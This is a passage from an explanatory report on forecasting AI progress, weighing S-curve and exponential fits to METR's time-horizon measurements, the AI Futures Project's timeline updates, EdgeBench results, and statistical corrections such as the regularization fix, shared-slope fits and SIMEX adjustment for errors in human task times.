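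Other forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, while the actual score was 80.9%. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, very close to the actual score of 1.13. Faulty tasks may explain part of the error on SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI's later audit suggested that scores might level off near 84%.

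The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all its quantitative predictions for 2025, reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged over categories so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

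The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published on its chart. The published curve was not a run of the model, and a coding error made it too steep in 2025. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The ratio of 1.04 is the fairer test of the model, but it is a weaker test than a registered forecast because the group chose the comparison run afterwards.

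Being on pace in 2025 is also weak evidence about whether doubling times are shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After ten months, the horizon is only 12% longer than it would be if the doubling time had stayed at 4.5 months. The gap reaches a factor of two, the usual size of METR's error bars, after about 19 months, in October 2026.

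The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, but each update in 2026 moved them earlier. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped using the time horizon as the main guide. They explained that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreement over superexponential growth leads to vastly different predictions.

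Their preferred replacement extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo assumed that AI doubled the engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This method needs no assumption about shrinking doubling times, but the starting speed-up is uncertain. If it were 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching an automated coder would take 44 months.

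The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also raised the estimate of how fast real events are moving to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may be because the group stopped scoring the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again after METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect 2027 to bring a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, which gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

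## Fits that predict a plateau, 2026

The AI 2027 forecasters thought the doubling time of METR's horizons was probably shrinking. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they call continued exponential growth plausible but argue that the data support a plateau about equally well. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper as a position paper under a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In that version, they also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

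### A succession of S-curves

The paper's best argument is that a new technology often improves quickly and then approaches a limit, so a long exponential trend may consist of several technologies that replaced one another. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the paper's forecast, gives a good example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The airspeed record kept rising as jet engines replaced propellers and newer kinds of jet replaced older ones. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next kind of engine.

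In Ge's account, language models first improved because developers used more data and larger models, until the cost became prohibitive. Later gains came from training models to reason through a problem in writing before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The effects of scaling and reasoning multiply each other, since reasoning is of little use without a strong base model.

If each technology multiplies the time horizon by 16 over its S-curve, and a new one takes off every 28 months, the horizon doubles four times every 28 months, or once every seven months on average, for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Growth stops after the last one levels off. A forecaster who sees only the combined horizon can't tell whether another technology is coming.

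Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Here x is time, σ is the logistic function, k is the number of technologies, and α is the time between their inflection points, which must be at least 2. Each factor grows like e^x before its inflection point and stays near 1 after it. The product therefore grows like e^(kx) at first, and like e^((k−j)x) once j factors have levelled off. After the last inflection point, the product stays between 1/4 and 1.

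The theorem fits METR's data less well than the general argument does. With four technologies, the growth rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the doubling time lengthens at every inflection point. On a logarithmic chart this is a line that bends downwards, whereas METR's horizons followed a straight line for years and, if anything, rose faster after 2024. The example with factors of 16 avoids the problem because each technology has almost no effect until it takes off. The model that Ge's team fitted to the data treats reasoning in a similar way:

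h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

The horizon h depends on base capability b and reasoning capability r, which both follow S-curves over time, and on the constants γ₁ and γ₂. For models without reasoning, r is zero.

### Two fits and their errors

The data were the 50% horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

Ge's team first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They then fitted the two-technology model to the models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. In that fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first version of o1, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

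The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons, and the square root of that error gives the size of a typical miss. The errors must be in square minutes, because if they were in square hours, even the best curve would typically miss by more than the longest horizon in the data.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
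| Two technologies, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two technologies, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two technologies, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

A spline is a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces. Ge and colleagues warn that they measured all these errors on the data they used for fitting, and that some of their models have more parameters than METR's. They also say the comparison is unfair because each method minimizes a different quantity. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while the single S-curve minimizes exactly the error in the table.

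The row for the two-technology model with exponentials shows how much this matters. That model becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched or beaten METR's error, but its error is more than eight times as large. The shape of the curve can't explain a difference that large, so the S-curves' lower errors are not good evidence for their shape.

As with the hyperbolic fit of 2025, measuring errors on the raw horizons gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, so the single S-curve is mostly a fit to the models of 2025. Those models can't show when the curve reached its inflection point, the date at which the horizon gains the most minutes per day. METR's estimates were 39 minutes for o1 and 59 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5 when METR measured GPT-5. Dividing each gain by the days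 between releases gives 0.25, 0.65, 0.21 and 0.93 minutes per day. The pace rises and falls by a factor of three or four because each horizon could be wrong by a factor of about two. The data include only one later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that could show that the peak had passed.

METR cites this kind of instability as a reason not to fit a logistic curve, since small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge's team assumed that the data already extended past the early part of the curve.

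### The ceiling and the models that passed it

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice that day's horizon. Interpolating between o3, released on 16 April, and Grok 4, released on 9 July, gives a horizon of about 103 minutes for that day and a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. This ceiling is calculated from METR's published horizons and does not appear in the paper. It should be roughly right, because the fitted curve typically misses the horizons by only 5 minutes. METR's revised paper had put o3 at 110 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to 3.7 hours.

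On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon above that ceiling, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models. This measurement alone would not refute the curve. If it was too high by a factor of two, the true horizon was 2.4 hours, which is below the ceiling.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose result was much harder to reconcile with the S-curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is more than one and a half times the implied ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, so the comparison is not exact, but the single S-curve had already failed. Alexander puts that curve first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification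 Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that kept predicting an end to the growth of solar power and to the fall in birth rates.

The two-technology model takes longer to test because it was not supposed to diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubling every seven months, the exponential reaches about 6.7 hours by then. Reasoning would be near its own inflection point, with half of its growth still to come, so the model's final ceiling should be at most about twice as high, or roughly 13 hours, and somewhat more if base capability had not quite levelled off. (These figures are also calculations, not the paper's.) The single S-curve would by then have been almost flat at 3.4 hours. The same researchers' two forecasts, drawn from the same 15 models, thus differed by a factor of two within five months, which supports their point that such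 forecasts are fragile.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A working week is about 40 hours, three times the two-technology model's ceiling.

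The doubling time of 3.6 months describes a trend through many models, so it can't exclude a slowdown that began after July. The length of the horizon is better evidence against the plateau, but it also counts against METR's long-run trend, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives only about 10 hours for November 2026. Both forecasts were too low, and their November values were too close together to tell from the measurement which model was better. The exponential can still reach 40 hours later, but the two-technology model would need a new technology to get there.

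A plateau may still exist outside the tasks that METR's horizon covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

### How long a trend can be expected to last

Ge and colleagues conclude that the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and they leave it to others to answer. Alexander proposes that people who know nothing about a trend's causes default to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is T/(T + s). He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends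 within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The result depends on which start date is used, because Alexander's rule counts the time since the trend last changed shape. If the doubling time shortened when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the current trend was only 20 months old when he wrote in May 2026. The chance of another change within two years is then 24/44, or 55%, though that change could be an acceleration as easily as a slowdown. Lindy's law is still a useful check on the S-curve fit, because it gives no reason to expect a trend to bend just when someone happens to analyze it.

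### Four trends that fit equally well

A February 2026 LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared trend shapes more fairly than Ge's team had, by fitting each one to the same task results with the same method. It used METR's larger task suite and included models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

METR first computes a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once with an item response model. The probability that a model solves a task is

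σ(a(θ − d)),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task. Ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for each model.

The random part of difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. If it takes people 10 minutes, it is about as hard for models as a typical 47-minute task.

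The post tried four trends for ability. A linear trend means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic trend means it grows superexponentially. A power law can bend upward or downward, and a saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with its 95% credible interval.

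| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The one-month dates look late compared with METR's forecasts, apparently because the post uses a calendar month of about 730 hours instead of 167 working hours. At the linear trend's doubling time of 4.3 months, the longer month adds about nine months.

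All four trends had a Brier score of 0.067 on the task results, and leave-one-out cross-validation also separated them only slightly. Cross-validation measures how well a trend predicts other results from the same period, when the curves nearly coincide, so it can hardly show which trend will be right in 2030.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the post left out models from before 2024, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older data, the four trends' cross-validation scores moved even closer together. None of the trends fitted well around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the data have a visible kink.

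### Why the prior decides

In Bayesian statistics, the odds between two trends after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under one trend than under the other. If the data are equally probable under both, the odds don't change. Someone who thought a plateau three times as likely as exponential growth and someone who thought the reverse can then both use the data correctly and keep their original odds.

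An even clearer case is another fit in the post, a trend that reaches infinity on a fixed date, like the hyperbola of 2025. The posterior for that date was almost identical to the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it, and an interval from such a fit only reflects the analyst's assumptions.

Not testing other priors is therefore a weakness of the post. Its author let AI coding tools choose the priors and expected the choice to matter little because there was so much data. But the many task results all come from a few dozen models at most, and the shape of the trend depends on how those models differ. More attempts at the same tasks would measure each model better but wouldn't extend the data to later dates.

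The power law could have shown growth slowing down, but the fitted curve showed it speeding up. Gradual deceleration over the observed period therefore looks unlikely, but an S-curve that has only just begun to level off remains plausible. The November 2026 horizons don't settle whether the trend will plateau, because a saturating trend could still stop at a horizon between a week and a month.

The credible intervals treat the human completion times as exact, and the author warned that this could matter a great deal. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later added uncertainty about those times to METR's own analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed more, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong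 as well, but the check could not cover this possible bias.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The same post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument starts from the wide variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length. For example, METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

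An 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a randomly picked task of that length.

If a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, it has a 97% chance on a task of the same length that is 2 logits easier and a 35% chance on one that is 2 logits harder. The mean of the three is 71%, so the model falls short of 80% on a random task, and its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than its typical one. At 50% the two horizons are equal, because the chances would be 50%, 88% and 12%, which average exactly 50%.

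For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with the figure of about 15 minutes that METR had reported. The post concluded that METR was calculating something close to the typical horizon and so overstating what models can do reliably.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its logistic curve to all tasks of a given length, hard and easy together, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. For the latest model at the time, he compared METR's 42 minutes with the post's 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal). The post's author conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was exactly marginal. Nguyen and Fithian later defined a horizon by the average success rate over tasks of a given length, which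 is the marginal meaning.

A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and also preferred the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, while the post's were a small fraction of METR's. He suspected that the post had treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. Many long tasks have only an estimated time, and he had heard that when tasks had both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurements. The post's author agreed that this could explain the gap. The marginal horizon is the better guide to success on an unfamiliar task, but the evidence doesn't support the claim of a tenfold error.

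The dispute over definitions affects forecasts less than the gap between 0.8 and 21 minutes suggests. Closing that gap takes 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at 4.3 months each. The linear trend's dates for an 80% horizon of one month are therefore 20 months apart, February 2029 under the typical definition and October 2030 under the marginal one. Under the quadratic trend, the dates are 11 months apart because each doubling takes less time than the last. Switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves the marginal date by 21 months, about as much as switching definitions does under the linear trend.

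### An S-curve with enough data

S-curves can forecast well under better conditions. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, measures how much AI agents improve while they work on a task. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs and games. Five models each attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt, and received feedback on their submissions. The evaluation software also scored their work at regular intervals.

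Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent working, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The R² was at least 0.997 for every model. That number alone means little for averages of scores that can only rise, but the researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. The typical error was below 1 point on a scale of 100 for all five models.

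The prediction was useful, though the scores had little room left to rise. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 after two hours to 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. The other models gained between 2.0 and 4.5 points in the last six hours. A straight line in log time through Opus 4.8's scores at two and six hours would predict 53.8 at twelve, 2.5 points too high. The curve had already begun to bend, so the fitted data contained some information about later scores.

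METR's series has none of these advantages. It has one point per model, each with a large error, and in early 2026 nobody knew whether it had begun to bend. EdgeBench's curves for single tasks, which have long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks, look more like METR's series. Only the average across tasks is smooth, and the fitting error fell steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

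Even the averaged data barely distinguish one S-curve from another. The researchers compared their formula with three other S-curves over 12, 28 and 72 hours, and the typical errors ranged from 0.390 to 0.404 points. A straight line in log time had an error of 0.717, so the data do show clearly that the scores level off.

The researchers prefer the logistic form because they can derive it from a simple theory. They treat a task as a network of partial results, in which each solved part helps to unlock its neighbours. If solved and unsolved parts are well mixed, the solved share x grows in log time at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), since progress needs both results to build on and parts still to solve. The theory fails when one unsolved part blocks all the parts that depend on it. The researchers also don't expect a single task to follow a smooth curve.

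They also interpret the ceiling as the score attainable over the period they fitted, not as an absolute limit. They fitted some runs of up to 72 hours, but on only 18 tasks and with new curves, so those fits don't test whether a ceiling estimated from 12 hours still holds at 72.

Each model's curve in EdgeBench levelled off within a day, but a plateau within a run can't be used to predict whether the next model will do better. EdgeBench also compared how much each model gained in its first two hours on 18 tasks where models started from similar scores. That gain grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026, and the fitted trend for the leading models doubled roughly every three months.

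## Measurements near the limit of the test, 2026

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. In late January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks from 79 families. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this suite nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

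Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model for which the limit of the test mattered a great deal. METR initially estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. After correcting an error in the fit, METR revised the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The longest task in the suite was no more than 30 hours, so the upper ends of both intervals are far beyond what it tested. Cotra counts 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

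The interval widened mostly at the top. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* gives METR's earlier interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6, while the lower limit is proportionally closer to the estimate for Opus 4.6. The two intervals come from different suites, but the pattern makes sense because plenty of tasks take a few hours and could show that a 12-hour estimate is too high, while hardly any are long enough to show that it is too low.

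METR's corrected time horizons for Opus 4.6 are 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which imply that β, the steepness of its logistic curve, is about 0.6. On 30-hour tasks, the curve still gives a success rate of 37%. The curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a β of 1, gives 3%. METR's tasks covered nearly the whole descent from success to failure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cover only the upper part for Opus 4.6, so the rest of its curve is extrapolated from the logistic formula.

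Adding easy tasks would not help much, because the information one attempt gives about the position of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. An attempt at a task that a model solves 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as an attempt at one it solves half the time.

In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. It added a notice to its page of current measurements saying that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The same page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon.

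### The penalty on steep curves

The error that METR corrected in March had made strong models look stronger and weak models look weaker. Alexander Barry explains it in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR. The fitting software should have chosen the horizon h and steepness β that made a model's recorded passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March it maximized

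10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

instead. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the recorded results, with some weighting of the tasks. Statisticians call the second term regularization, and often add one to keep coefficients from growing large by chance. Here it made every curve a little too flat.

Flattening the curve can raise or lower the horizon, depending on how well the model does on the suite. For any β, the best h makes the average predicted success rate equal the actual one, so a flatter curve pivots around a point somewhere among the available tasks. A strong model succeeds more than half the time at that point, so its curve crosses 50% at longer tasks, and flattening moves the crossing to still longer ones. A weak model succeeds less than half the time there, so flattening moves its crossing to shorter tasks.

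Take two invented models whose curves swing around one-hour tasks. The strong one solves 70% of those tasks and the weak one 30%.

| Model and horizon | β = 1 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, 50% horizon | 140 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Strong, 80% horizon | 35 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Weak, 50% horizon | 26 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Weak, 80% horizon | 6.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls for both models, and by more for the weak one. Barry reports the same pattern in METR's data. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, generally raised 80% horizons, and had a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models.

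The mistake lengthened late horizons and shortened early ones, which also made the trend too steep. The distortion was small, since a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

### Easy tasks that strong models fail

Removing the penalty did not make the curves steep enough. Language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a steep logistic curve fits these failures poorly because its predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(0.001), or 6.9. That is ten times the 0.69 lost for a failure at the horizon, where the predicted rate is 50%. The software can most easily reduce the loss from failures on easy tasks by flattening the whole curve.

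Barry tested how much short tasks affect the estimated horizon by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Judging by these figures, the slope of the fitted curve, β, rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because so few tasks constrain the far end of its curve.

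A model's 80% time horizon may also shrink when the model gets better at harder tasks, those near its 20% horizon. METR explains in its January note on the limitations of time horizons that this can happen because two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. METR recommends a more flexible curve, and says it had not used one partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

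In the March analysis for METR, Barry tried eleven alternatives. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, on the idea that even people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 tries. Another uses the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. A third keeps the logistic curve but minimizes squared errors, which penalizes a failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% only four times as much as a failure at 50%. The simplest uses no curve and averages a model's success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

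For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Most of these methods shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models changed less.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too lenient, because a model's results on one variant of a task strongly predict its results on the others. A logistic curve with the same slope, β, for all models predicted best. With this shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over eight hours (calculated from Barry's later adjustments to it).

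The shared slope does well because a single model's results are too noisy to determine β, and sharing the slope keeps a few odd failures from flattening one model's curve on their own. Barry arrived at it after the earlier mistake of pulling each model's β towards zero, which had little justification. Pulling β towards the average of all models seemed sensible, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to an infinitely strong pull, which gives every model the same β.

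This is a good reason to prefer the shared slope on tasks of up to about a day. But the held-out families come from the same suite, so we can't tell from this test which curve is right beyond 30 hours, where much of the interval for Opus 4.6 lies.

### The influence of a few tasks

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

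A drop like that could mean Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Almost all of the difference from Opus 4.5 on those tasks came from RE-Bench, where models have to make machine-learning code run faster or perform better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks for memorized RE-Bench material found none.

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
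|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 seems to be good at optimization problems in general, so Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, cheating didn't inflate the 12-hour figure, but the figure still depends heavily on how many optimization problems METR happened to include among its long tasks. An equally careful evaluator who replaced a few of them with debugging problems could have measured seven hours.

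METR's bootstrap allows for this by resampling families and tasks, which is why the intervals are so wide. Running each task more often would narrow them very little, because after a model has failed a task once or twice, further attempts mostly repeat the result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if attempts at the same task were independent and METR's fitted success rates were correct.

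### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap does not account for errors in task lengths. METR's fit treats each human time as exact, but for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had solved and from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated before timing anyone. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

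Errors in recorded task length bias the longest lengths upwards even when they are equally likely to go either way. Suppose 40 tasks truly take 8 hours and 10 truly take 24, and that METR records a tenth of the tasks in each group at three times their true length and a tenth at a third of it. Then 12 tasks are recorded as taking 24 hours, but four of them really take 8. A model that can do 8-hour tasks and nothing longer would appear to solve a third of the 24-hour ones. This inflates the measured time horizons of models near the limit of the suite.

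The same errors shorten 80% horizons. A day-long task that METR has recorded as taking two hours looks like a two-hour task that the model can't do, and a few such failures are enough to bring a success rate below 80%.

A crude remedy is to treat every task estimated at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Barry considers this cap conservative, since several tasks probably do take that long. The cap shortened recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of how long the longest tasks take can't be the main reason for the high figures.

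The more ambitious remedy is a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the data, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the recorded times by random factors, with a variance λ times that of the existing errors, and refitted the horizons on 200 such datasets for each value of λ. The average horizon followed

(horizon with added noise)/(original horizon) = e^(cλ),

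where c is a fitted constant. Setting λ to −1 then estimates the horizon without any errors. For Opus 4.6 under METR's standard curve, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. Put the other way round, doubling the variance of the errors lengthened the horizon by a bit more than half on average.

SIMEX estimates the effect of removing noise by extrapolating from the effect of adding it, with no data at lower noise levels. The effect also varied widely between simulated datasets, from no change to a 150% increase in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon when the added noise equalled the noise already in the data. Barry concludes that the true correction could be from 0 to 60%. The correction was small for models before Opus 4.5.

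The table gives the corrected 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under four curves, with and without the public tasks. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, which here treats a failure as a death.

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

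The curves agree much better after the correction. It lowered the horizon from the shared slope by only 6% and lowered the others more, bringing them closer to it. Errors in the human times flatten a model's curve, as do the old penalty and the failures on easy tasks, but one model's curve can flatten less when the slope is estimated from all models at once. The agreement is some further support for the shared slope, though all four rows depend on the same assumptions about the noise.

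The figures for private tasks are close to the bottom of METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and two are slightly below it. They combine several choices that each shorten the horizon, so they are better read as low estimates than as the most likely values. Lowering the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes has a modest effect on a forecast, removing about two thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

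### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All four of those curves assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 contradicts this. They had replaced METR's formula with

logit(p) = αⱼ − β·f(log t),

where αⱼ is the ability of model j, and f is a flexible curve that can only rise. Both f and β are the same for all 26 models. In tests for METR, Barry had given each model a flexible curve of its own and found no improvement over the shared-slope logistic. A common curve has far more data behind it, because every model's results help to show how hard tasks of a given length are.

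They also fitted a fuller version in which each task's difficulty varies around f, and tasks from the same family share part of that variation. The Bayesian reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had let difficulty vary similarly, but around a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian compared both versions with the shared-slope logistic, the strongest competitor, on held-out families. Both versions did better in all twelve combinations of four ways to score the predictions and three ways to weight the tasks. The evidence comes from pooling the models, because the improvement for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance.

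The curve f is close to straight except in the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon considerably. A model with a horizon of 15 minutes is only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks of any given length than one with a horizon of 4 minutes, though METR's chart shows almost two doublings between them. This mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which METR calculated assuming a straight line.

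For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this reanalysis does little to settle whether Opus 4.6 could do seven-hour or twelve-hour tasks. It is also not evidence against the exponential trend, because the fit doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian warn that somewhere beyond 30 hours, the rise in difficulty with task length might flatten again or become steeper, making the horizon leap or stall without a matching change in ability. A straight-line fit would not reveal either. They therefore recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows.

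### Uncertain levels, steadier growth

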